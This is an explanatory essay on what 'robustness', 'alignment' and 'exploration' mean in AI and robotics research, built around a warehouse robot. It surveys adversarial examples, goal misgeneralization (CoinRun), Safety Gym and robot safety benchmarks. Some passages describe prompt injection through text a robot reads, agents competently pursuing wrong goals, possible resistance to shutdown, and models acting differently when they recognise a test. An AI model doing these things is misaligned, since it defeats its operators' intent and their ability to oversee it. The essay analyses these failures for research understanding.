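A calculation shows why an invisible change can be enough. Suppose the robot detects people by multiplying the brightness of each of the 10,000 pixels in a small image, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A total above zero means "person". For a worker in the aisle, the total is 1.5. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.02, each in the direction that lowers the total, lowers it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, and the robot no longer detects anyone. Random noise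 of the same size would shift the total by only about 0.02, because most of the changes would cancel out. Testing the camera on noisy pictures therefore reveals very little about its resistance to an attacker.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned researchers against concentrating on the ball of small changes around each input. Real attackers don't need to keep their changes small. Malware only has to get past the detector, whether or not it resembles a harmless program, and someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the picture. In the warehouse, a jacket with a strange pattern might hide a worker from the camera, and the image would be far outside any ball the developer tested.

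Control theory also considers the worst case over a stated set. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) proposes using H-infinity methods from control theory, like those used for LIGO, to keep a network's training stable when somebody corrupts the data. It also distinguishes stability from robustness, which control theorists usually treat together. Stability concerns how a system reacts to small disturbances, often whether it returns to an equilibrium, while robustness concerns whether a model's outputs stay good when its inputs are uncertain.

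### New conditions and randomised simulations

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, and it can happen without an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden but should disregard one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The set of such cases can't be described as a ball around an ordinary photograph. New lamps in the warehouse might brighten every pixel by 0.3, far more than the attacker's 0.02, and the scene would still be clear to a person. Researchers usually report this kind of robustness as the loss of accuracy on a new set of examples. This is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that the system will classify any particular image correctly.

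Robotics researchers try to prepare for such shifts with domain randomization. They train the robot in a simulator while varying properties such as friction, loads, lighting and colours. They hope the real warehouse will then be just one more variation. Developers could train the reversing manoeuvre this way, drawing a new cart length for each episode from the same range of 0.67 m to 2 m.

The result would still not be robust in the control theorist's sense, which requires the policy to work for every cart in the set, because training maximises the average score over the sampled carts. Suppose a successful manoeuvre earns 6 points, a jackknife earns nothing, and one cart in 100 is of the shortest kind. A policy that always jackknifes with the shortest carts and succeeds with all the others scores 5.94 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.1 of the best possible score,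 it could end with this policy.

### Manipulated prompts

For language models, "robust" usually means that the model keeps behaving as its developer intended when someone words an input to change that behaviour. A user might disguise a harmful request as fiction, or a document the model reads might contain instructions that its operator never gave. A note taped to a crate could manipulate the warehouse robot in the second way if the robot's language model treats any text in view as an order.

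A ball describes these changes poorly because the distance between two texts doesn't track the difference in their meanings. Rewording a whole request can leave its meaning unchanged, while adding "not" to "take the solvent to table 4" reverses it. The model should give the same response after the first change and a different one after the second. A test of robustness therefore depends on somebody's judgement about which differences should matter, and a good result against a list of known tricks shows robustness only to those tricks.

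### Robustness in an ISO standard and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, published in 2022, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. The definition has the same parts as the one in control theory, but it doesn't limit the changes a system must withstand. No machine meets it literally, since the cart controller fails with a short enough cart and any robot fails in a fire. Anyone applying the definition has to choose a range of circumstances, and two companies that choose different ranges can both claim robustness under the standard.

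Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. Unlike the ISO standard, it names some of the changes a system must withstand. Providers must make the system as resilient as they can to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, including those that arise through contact with people. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to do this, which is close to the idea of fault tolerance in safety engineering.

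The Act covers adversarial examples, the hostile inputs described above, in its cybersecurity provisions. If a machine learning researcher reports that a vision system has poor adversarial robustness, an EU lawyer would therefore treat this mainly as a security weakness. Neither text covers which goal a system pursues when circumstances change, except to the extent that the developer's measure of performance happens to reveal it.

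### Competence and goals

AI risk researchers distinguish robustness of capabilities from robustness of alignment. *2-D Robustness* (2019), an Alignment Forum post by Vlad Mikulik, proposed measuring them on separate axes instead of a single scale. A trained agent that breaks down in a new situation fails on the capabilities axis, while one that competently pursues something other than what its developers wanted fails on the alignment axis.

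The two failures score equally badly on the developer's measure, but their consequences differ. A warehouse robot that loses its way under new lamps stops or wanders. A robot that navigates perfectly to the wrong place makes a delivery there. Mikulik thought the second kind of failure was generally more dangerous, since a sufficiently capable agent might also obstruct people who try to shut it down. For some systems, an agent that becomes "totally confused" in new situations might be better than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

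Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked why a classifier that mistakes a doctored picture of a panda for something else has failed in capability and not in its objective, if its objective is to classify pandas accurately. Another replied that a robot which plans by searching through possible movements is a clearer case, because it can have the right objective and still get stuck when the search is too hard. The same reader admitted that, in theory, one can always reinterpret incompetent behaviour as the competent pursuit of a strange goal. In practice, further training or a changed prompt often shows whether a system is incompetent or pursuing a different goal.

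### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, against a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

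The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agents had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so it was not heading for the wall either. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

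Scores alone can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often collects it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

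To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path was better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule without one. If a goal explains the path better and the reward is still low, the agent has the wrong goal. On a small grid, the test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour above 99.9% for paths that reliably led to the wrong square, and at about 7% for paths that wandered after the starting point changed. The test is relevant to the measurement difficulty Mikulik raised, though Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

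Cases of goal misgeneralization were first called "objective robustness failures", the term Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey used in an early summary of the work in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The team later adopted the current name, which Shah had proposed, to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and to avoid having two terms for the same thing. In CoinRun, the reward was specified correctly, but the agents scored poorly on it.

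The change of name also changed how the word "robust" is used. In 2021 the agent's failure was a lack of robustness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) instead makes robustness part of the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to be "robustly capable" in the new conditions but at pursuing the wrong goal. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "robust" alone whether an agent behaved well when its surroundings changed.

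### How rare the telling cases can be

Later work has examined how much variety in training is enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the easier substitute lead to different behaviour there. In the paper, training counts as successful if the agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a set margin of the best possible. The paper proves that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than that margin, an agent that always pursues the substitute can count as successfully trained. The reasoning is the same as for the one cart in 100.

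The experiments used three small maze games. In one, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner. With domain randomization, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third game, 1% was enough. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not enough in every game.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, the largest gap between the best possible score and its own. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method finds such levels and repeats them. Using regret also avoids rewarding a robot for standing still, since a robot that could have delivered a crate but didn't has high regret. The most advanced version learned the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000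 was distinguishing. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. With a more realistic estimate, it did worse than domain randomization in the hardest game.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, and trained some of them afterwards to reach a second object. They then offered the agents pairs of unfamiliar objects. The choices were far from random, and by giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded.

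In one study, agents tended to follow shape more than colour. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Developers don't yet have a simple, reliable rule for predicting which feature an agent will learn to follow.

The clearest demonstrations of goal misgeneralization still come from games and mazes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a related effect in a language model navigating a grid. The model solved every puzzle in which it needed a key to open a door, but objects that looked like goals and were useless for the task also influenced its path. The paper suggests that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. It does not call this goal misgeneralization.

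### When more robust is worse

Suppose that during the warehouse robot's training the developer randomised the lighting, the loads and the layout of the aisles, but always kept the solvent cabinet next to packing table 4. The robot could have learned either "take solvent to the cabinet" or "take solvent to table 4", and it learned the second. One weekend the staff move the cabinet across the building and put a heater in its place.

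A robot that copes badly with the change gets lost on 90 of its next 100 solvent runs. Staff complain and somebody investigates, by which time 10 bottles are beside the heater. A robot with better navigation delivers all 100 there, promptly and without touching anyone. Measured by completed trips, robustness has risen from 10% to 100%, and the developer might report this as a safety improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the same concern about advanced AI systems, that methods which make a system's capabilities more robust but leave its goal wrong could make the outcome worse.

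## Alignment

The robot that takes every bottle of solvent to the heater navigates perfectly but has the wrong goal, so AI risk researchers would call it misaligned. A robotics engineer who heard that the robot had "an alignment problem" might first check whether someone had knocked its camera out of position. "Alignment" has at least eight technical senses that apply to this robot, each concerning a different pair of things that should match.

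| Sense | What ought to match | A failure on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-to-arm calibration | The camera's coordinates and the arm's | The gripper closes beside the crate |
| Alignment in time | The stages of several demonstrations | The arm blends one person's reach with another's lift |
| Simulation to reality | The simulator and the machine | The real robot stops later than the simulated one |
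| Representation alignment | The features the robot uses and those people care about | It carries an open tin of paint on its side |
| Instruction following | A language model's answers and the user's requests | It replies to an order with another order |
| Intent alignment | What the system tries to do and what its operator wants | It takes solvent to table 4 after the cabinet has moved |
| Impact alignment | What the system achieves and what its operator wants | It brings the wrong one of two blue crates |
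| Value alignment | The system's conduct and human values | It hands solvent to a would-be poisoner |

### Cameras, clocks and simulators

Camera-to-arm calibration is a geometric problem. The camera locates a crate relative to itself, and software converts that position into the arm's coordinates. If a knock turns the camera by two degrees, a crate handle one metre away appears about 3.5 cm from its real position, and the gripper misses it.

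Demonstrations used to teach a robot the same task can run at different speeds. Suppose two people each guide a robot's arm through lifting a crate, one in eight seconds and the other in twelve. Five seconds in, the first is already lifting while the second is still reaching, so averaging the recordings second by second would give a movement that neither person made. Software therefore aligns the recordings, often with dynamic time warping, by stretching and compressing them until the same stages coincide.

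Engineers also align a simulator with the machine it imitates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "digital twin alignment" in *SafeVLA*, where they adjusted the simulator's physics settings until its robot moved like their real one. If the warehouse robot's worn brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s², the developer would set the simulator's braking rate to 2 instead of 3. The phrase "safety alignment" in the paper's subtitle has nothing to do with simulators.

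Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, apply the word to the features a robot uses. A person carrying a mug of coffee keeps track of its tilt and of whose laptop is underneath, but a robot that learned the task from camera images may track neither. They score the match as

ψ = −min_F Σ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

φ_H stands for the person's features and φ_R for the robot's. F is a linear conversion from the robot's features to the person's, and the sum is the error that remains, over all situations, after the best such conversion. The last term subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for every feature the robot keeps.

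Suppose warehouse staff judge how well a robot carries an open tin of paint by the tin's tilt and its distance from people. If the robot's features are only position and speed, no conversion can recover the tilt from them, so the error is large. Keeping every pixel of the camera image preserves the information, but the penalty is large because the robot could come to rely on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor. *What Matters to You* (2023) compares which videos, in sets of three, a person and a robot's network treat as similar. Bobu and colleagues connect this to value alignment, since a robot can't learn an objective that depends on tilt if none of its features captures tilt.

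### Trying, succeeding and having good values

The narrowest common definition among AI risk researchers comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), and he repeated it on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021). A system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, however competent it is. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its operator wants them is still aligned.

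By this definition, a warehouse robot that brings the wrong blue crate is aligned if it was trying to bring the one the worker meant. Christiano adds that an aligned system would also try to find out what its operator wants, so the robot should ask "which blue crate?" if it can. The robot with the heater is not aligned by this definition, because the staff want the solvent in its cabinet.

Critch reports that people usually define alignment as getting a system either to try or to succeed in doing what a person or institution wants. Critch calls the first version intent alignment and the second impact alignment. In the example of the wrong blue crate, only impact alignment fails. As with Mikulik's two axes of robustness, a low success rate alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

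In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks what a system should be aligned with. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the candidates as instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want), informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose a packer tells the robot to "keep the crates coming". A robot that follows the instruction literally keeps piling up crates after the order is complete, while one that follows the intention stops. One that follows revealed preferences no longer offers the packer a pause, because the packer always declines. One that follows informed preferences or interests would take account of the packer's bad back. One that follows values would also consider the colleague at the next table, who is boxed in by the crates.

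Gabriel points out that people's intentions may be faulty even when they express them clearly. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds the political difficulty that, unless people agree on the principles together, some will impose their views on the rest. The senses of alignment differ in the case of the employee who wants solvent to poison someone. The robot understands the request, tries to fulfil it and succeeds, so it is intent aligned and impact aligned with that employee, but not value aligned.

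Critch also mentions a much broader sense, in which society develops and uses AI in ways that fit human values, and suggests a different name for it, such as "civilizational alignment". Most technical work concerns one person and one system. If two companies share the warehouse and each has a robot perfectly aligned with its own manager, the robots can still block each other's aisles.

### Getting language models to follow instructions

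David Krueger's second 2026 post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, describes how the word "alignment" moved into ordinary AI development. It originally named the hard technical problem in existential safety, that of building a system that people can delegate to without its acting against them. Many AI researchers thought the problem silly. OpenAI then released GPT-3, which could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, because it had been trained only to predict text. A user could get it to translate "apple" as "pomme" by first listing other fruit with their French names, but had to think of that trick. Further training turned such models into products that needed no tricks, and AI researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

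Before that training, the warehouse robot's language model might answer "take the blue crate to packing table 4" with "take the red crate to packing table 5", because lists of orders often continue that way. Afterwards, it produces steps for the robot to carry out. This is progress, but Krueger distinguishes it from getting a model to *want* to do what people want. A model can follow instructions for several reasons, and it can fail to follow them because it doesn't know how.

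### Does the blur make things look better?

Krueger argues that mixing the senses of "alignment" causes five confusions, all of which make the situation look better than it is. The most important is between alignment and assurance, which here, as at York, means evidence that the system has the property. Krueger thinks that when researchers call a model very aligned, they mean that it seems so to them. Developers don't write a model's goals into it line by line, so checking what it learned may be harder than training it.

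The other four follow a similar pattern. People call models "aligned" as if this were a yes-or-no matter, although every model misbehaves sometimes. When they report that a tool follows instructions, listeners conclude that an independent agent could safely be put in charge. They speak as though current methods will work on much more capable systems, even though those systems might deceive their testers. They equate solving alignment with preventing catastrophe, although an AI system could be aligned with a company that cares only about profit or with people planning a coup.

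If the robot's language model handles all 1,000 of the developer's test instructions as intended, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 500 trips a day, that is three failures every two days. Even this limit assumes that real instructions resemble the test ones and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Casper and colleagues report that some models behave differently when they recognise one.

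For outcomes that must never happen, the standard is far higher. Critch calculates that each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for a million operations to have just a 55% chance of all avoiding some disaster. Showing that by testing alone would take about five million trials without a failure. "Very aligned" could describe a model that meets this standard or one that has merely passed the 1,000 tests.

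Krueger's claim that the confusions all point the same way is less secure. When a developer reports good news using a word's narrow sense and the listener hears the broad sense, the product sounds better than it is. With bad news, it sounds worse. If the developer reports that the robot's model is "misaligned" because it brings the wrong crate in 2% of trials, a newspaper reader may picture a machine with hostile plans. Krueger's distinction between wanting and knowing how corrects that mistake too. But companies announce good news about their products more readily than bad, so Krueger is probably right about the direction of confusion in company announcements. The post quotes no announcement that misled anyone, so it explains how the word can mislead but doesn't show how often it does.

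An alignment researcher could answer that all claims about evidence work this way. A mechanic who says "the brakes are sound" means that they passed inspection, and nobody accuses the mechanic of confusing soundness with inspection. Christiano's definition also covers only what the system is trying to do, not how anybody would know. This defence is fair for specialists talking to each other but weaker for everyone else, because a mechanic can measure a brake disc and knows from experience how thin is too thin, while nobody has a comparable way to measure what a language model is trying to do.

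### Khlaaf's lane change

Heidy Khlaaf objects instead to merging alignment with safety. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) for the security firm Trail of Bits, addressing AI developers. The paper reached a wider research audience when it was posted to a preprint server in June 2026. The argument has four steps.

1. Value alignment means designing AI systems whose goals and behaviours "can be assured to align with human values" throughout their operation.
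2. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Intent and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is one type of system requirement.
3. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a harmful or undesirable way. The harm can come from the intent itself, or from a failure in trying to meet it.
4. Meeting the intent is therefore not enough for safety, and alignment should not count as a subset of safety.

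Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force any road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². Suppose the car changes lanes at 25 m/s, ten metres ahead of another car doing 30 m/s. The driver behind takes a second to react. By then the gap has shrunk to five metres, and the driver must lose 5 m/s before it closes, which means braking at 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5 m/s². The automated car is in the correct lane for its turn, as its passenger wanted, but it has broken the safety requirement.

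For a warehouse robot, "bring staff the items they ask for" is a system requirement, and "give solvent only to people trained to handle it" is a safety requirement. The robot can satisfy the first while violating the second.

Classing alignment as a requirement, as the second step does, doesn't place it outside safety, because safety requirements are requirements too, as Khlaaf's example shows. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which makes harm the starting point of the analysis whatever anyone intended. The meaning of alignment also shifts between the first two steps. The definition in the first is about human values, but Khlaaf then treats alignment as a system "meeting its intent".

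A defender of value alignment could object that most people's values include not hurting bystanders. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should take account of people other than the user. On this view, a value-aligned car would take the driver behind into account, and a value-aligned robot would refuse to help the poisoner. Khlaaf's argument would then apply only to alignment with instructions or intent.

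The reply refutes the second step. But alignment is still not a subset of safety, because human values include much besides avoiding harm, such as getting the crates delivered. If anything, avoiding harm is part of value alignment. Safety engineering is also still necessary. Khlaaf anticipated the reply and answered that even well-intentioned specifications produce unforeseen harms, so developers still need risk assessments and additional oversight.

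The robot would hit the worker crouching behind a sheet of cardboard however good the values it was trying to act on. If we defined value alignment by results, so that a robot that hits people is not aligned, nobody could call the robot aligned before doing the hazard analysis that Khlaaf asks for.

### "Safety alignment" for robots

Robotics researchers have combined the terms "safety" and "alignment" in work on vision-language-action models. In the first version of *SafeVLA*, Zhang and colleagues defined alignment as keeping AI behaviour in line with human intentions and values, and cited the training that stops language models from producing harmful content. Their own constraints were narrower than that definition. One cost counted objects that the robot moved or turned too far, and the other counted collisions that could damage the robot.

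One study used constrained reinforcement learning on a model that had already learned household tasks by imitation. In simulated houses, it compared this approach mainly with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
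| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The headline 83.58% cut in cost is for the total over the three tasks. About 94% of FLaRe's total came from collisions of the kind that could damage the robot, so most of the gain in "safety" comes from the robot bumping into walls and furniture less. The developers also set the cost budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost. That allows roughly 8.7 per run on the fetching task, so a policy with a cost of eight satisfies the constraint.

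Zhang and colleagues presented the later version at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference. It sorts the dangers into five types: tight corners, obstacles the robot has seen but can no longer see, clusters of fragile objects, precariously placed objects such as a knife on a table edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. The five types do not include people. When its task was impossible, the trained model behaved much better than FLaRe, with an average cost of 2.20 against 71.68. Zhang and colleagues also ran a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot, but they give no figures for it.

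Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that their constraints did not depend on the instruction, and that real robots would still need external protection such as physical barriers. A warehouse robot trained this way would scrape fewer shelves, but it would still obey an instruction to bring solvent to someone who planned to poison people with it.

Later work mostly criticizes the budget. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective, and instead enforces explicit limits while the robot runs. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) train a network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. If it can, training rewards only the task; otherwise, it rewards only getting back to safety. On five simulated benchmarks, the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation rose by an average of 13 percentage points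 over SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi report that the safety cost fell by 57%, although the figures in their main table give 55% in total, or 47% averaged over the benchmarks. Even the best result was only 68% of runs, and they haven't tested the method on a physical robot. Their default scoring for navigation depends on an obstacle's distance but not its type, so a worker and a stack of pallets at the same distance would score the same.

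*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked existing robot models against fixed limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15° of tilt for an object it is carrying. Fifteen models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still broke a limit in 18–28% of runs. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful runs broke a limit. A warehouse robot that puts the blue crate on table 4 but pushes a scanner 6 mm along the way would complete its task and break the 5 mm limit.

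Fan and colleagues then trained one model on 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting point. This is a form of the preference training that developers use on language models. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The simulated scenes contain no people, and the paper leaves human proximity to future work.

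*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers harmful instructions as well as collisions. In some tasks a robot must avoid a human hand holding an object, and in others it must refuse a malicious instruction or notice that an innocent-sounding one is dangerous. But the paper tests the two abilities on different systems, with eight robot control models on the physical tasks and two reasoning models on the instructions. Its training data excludes the instruction tasks so that they measure what the models can already do. The warehouse robot needs both abilities at once, since a worker with a hand on table 4 may also be the one giving a bad order.

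Nearly all this training happens in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video-generating model to predict collisions, so that a policy can practise in generated scenes. Zhang and colleagues judged that collecting enough unsafe examples on real robots would be prohibitively expensive. Another difficulty in borrowing alignment methods from language models, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), is that a robot's unsafe attempts during training, unlike a chatbot's bad sentences, have physical consequences.

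## Exploration

Safe RL researchers use "exploration" for the movements a robot tries during training, and "safe exploration" for the effort to keep those movements harmless. But "exploration" has at least four technical senses that apply to this robot, and some AI risk researchers have used "safe exploration" for a different problem.

### Maps, carts, random moves and varied answers

In robotics, exploration often means mapping an unknown place. Suppose the warehouse robot arrives in a building that has no floor plan. Its software divides the floor into squares 10 cm wide, which makes 240,000 squares for a floor of 60 m by 40 m, and uses the distance sensors to mark each one as empty, occupied or unknown. Yamauchi (1997), in *A frontier-based approach for autonomous exploration*, proposed sending the robot to frontiers, which are the borders between empty squares and unknown ones. The software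 groups neighbouring border squares into regions, ignores the smallest regions and sends the robot to the nearest of the others. From there the sensors reach further, the border moves outward, and the robot repeats the process until it can reach no more frontiers. The project's web page, *Frontier-Based Exploration*, shows a Nomad 200 robot mapping a real office this way. The procedure involves no random movement, and the robot travels only through space it has already found to be empty.

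For control theorists, the unknown is usually how the machine behaves. In the earlier example of reversing with a cart, the angle x between robot and cart changed at the rate ax + u, where u was the robot's steering and a depended on the length of the cart. An adaptive controller can estimate a as it runs. But if the cart is perfectly in line and the robot isn't turning, then x and u are both zero, and the measurements are the same for every cart. To learn anything about a, the robot has to disturb the cart, which control theorists call exciting the system. If it lets the angle reach 2° and then doesn't steer for half a second, the angle grows to 2.6° with the longest permitted cart and to 4.2° with the shortest.

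A controller that keeps the cart straight therefore stops producing the data it would need to improve. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum analysed this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. A dual controller has to steer the system as well as current knowledge allows, and also experiment to steer better later. Suppose a deliberate wobble takes two seconds, and knowing the cart's length saves half a second on every later manoeuvre. The wobble makes up the lost time after four manoeuvres, so it is worth doing at the start of a shift but not before the last delivery. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task to find the best decision at each stage, can in principle find the ideal balance. The calculation is often impractical, so engineers use approximations.

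In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions of uncertain value instead of the one that currently looks best. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the warehouse robot makes 10 decisions a second with ε = 5%, it picks a random action every two seconds on average, or 14,400 times in an eight-hour shift.

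Most of these draws are harmless, such as a slight turn in an empty aisle. But if the robot has to brake for somebody 400 times in a shift, a random draw replaces the first braking command about 20 times. About once a shift, random draws replace the first two commands in a row, which can add 30 cm to the stopping distance at full speed. The rule applies whether or not anyone is nearby. Other methods are less indiscriminate. Some choose an action more often the better it looks, and others add a small reward, called an entropy bonus, for keeping several actions probable.

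Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning use "exploration" to mean sampling varied answers to the same request. A setting called temperature is one way to control the variety. If a model gives the next word a 90% chance of being "blue" and a 10% chance of being "red", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the chances to 75% and 25%.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploration Hacking* why training needs this variety. In one common algorithm, the model answers each request several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the warehouse robot's language model writes eight plans for one delivery, and three earn 1 point while five earn nothing. The average is 0.375, so training makes the three good plans more probable and the others less probable. If all eight plans were identical, each would earn exactly the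 average, and the model would learn nothing from the rewards. A program can score the plans without moving the robot, so the danger of a bad attempt depends heavily on the kind of exploration.

### Safety Gym

Researchers understood safe exploration in several ways before they had a standard test for it. The document *safe exploration*, from the University of British Columbia's computer science department, lists three. A robot crawling through earthquake rubble must not get stuck. A chemical plant that experiments with its process must keep its revenue above a minimum. A robot helicopter must stay within a set of states that an expert has marked as safe.

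Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), all at OpenAI, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard instead in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. Amodei had listed safe exploration among the "concrete problems" of 2016. The three objected that a floor on reward mixes up doing the task well with doing it safely. They also rejected definitions that require every mistake to be reversible, because these forbid good irreversible actions too, such as the warehouse robot loading a crate onto a truck that is about to leave.

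Safety Gym is a benchmark of simulated environments with three robots: a simple one that moves on a flat plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box. Every combination of robot and task has three levels of clutter, which makes 27 environments. Nine contain no dangers, and the other 18 contain some mixture of forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

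At each time step the environment returns a reward and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 if it hasn't. The designers decided what counts as unsafe. In the easier version of the goal task, the scene contains one vase but hitting it adds no cost, so the robot can hit it and still get a perfect safety score.

Ray and colleagues recommended three measurements:

- the average return of the final policy
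- the average cost per episode of the final policy, compared with the budget
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of time steps

The cost rate measures safety during exploration because it includes every accident on the way to the final policy. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" set a budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, or a cost rate of 0.025. An agent exactly at this limit throughout a typical training run of 10 million steps would have been unsafe for 250,000 of them. The paper acknowledges that a run whose costs swing up and down can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

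They tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and three that try to stay within the budget. Two of these three, the Lagrangian versions, use the adjustable penalty λ described earlier. The third, constrained policy optimization (CPO), recalculates its penalty at every update to stay within the budget throughout training. The table gives averages over the 18 environments with dangers, scaled so that PPO scores 1.

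| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The agents that ignored cost earned much more reward by behaving unsafely. The Lagrangian agents mostly stayed within the budget but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO exceeded the budget in almost every environment, contradicting an earlier paper with Achiam as first author. Doggo learned to move well when cost was ignored, but under the Lagrangian methods its return fell to 0–5% of PPO's. These were baselines with hand-tuned settings and three runs per environment, so they show the state of the field in 2019, not the best each algorithm could do.

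AI risk researchers have objected that a designer who can write the wrong reward can also write the wrong cost, so constraints may only move the alignment problem somewhere else. Ray and colleagues replied that a system can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also expected a rule such as "do not strike a human" to transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. The reply is reasonable, but Safety Gym didn't test it, because its designers wrote the costs by hand.

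### Learning on real robots

Safety Gym's accidents were all simulated. For real robots, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes constrained reinforcement learning, or a filter that blocks dangerous actions, as an established approach. The braking filter from the section on control theory could block any dangerous actions among the warehouse robot's 14,400 random draws, if its distance and braking figures are right.

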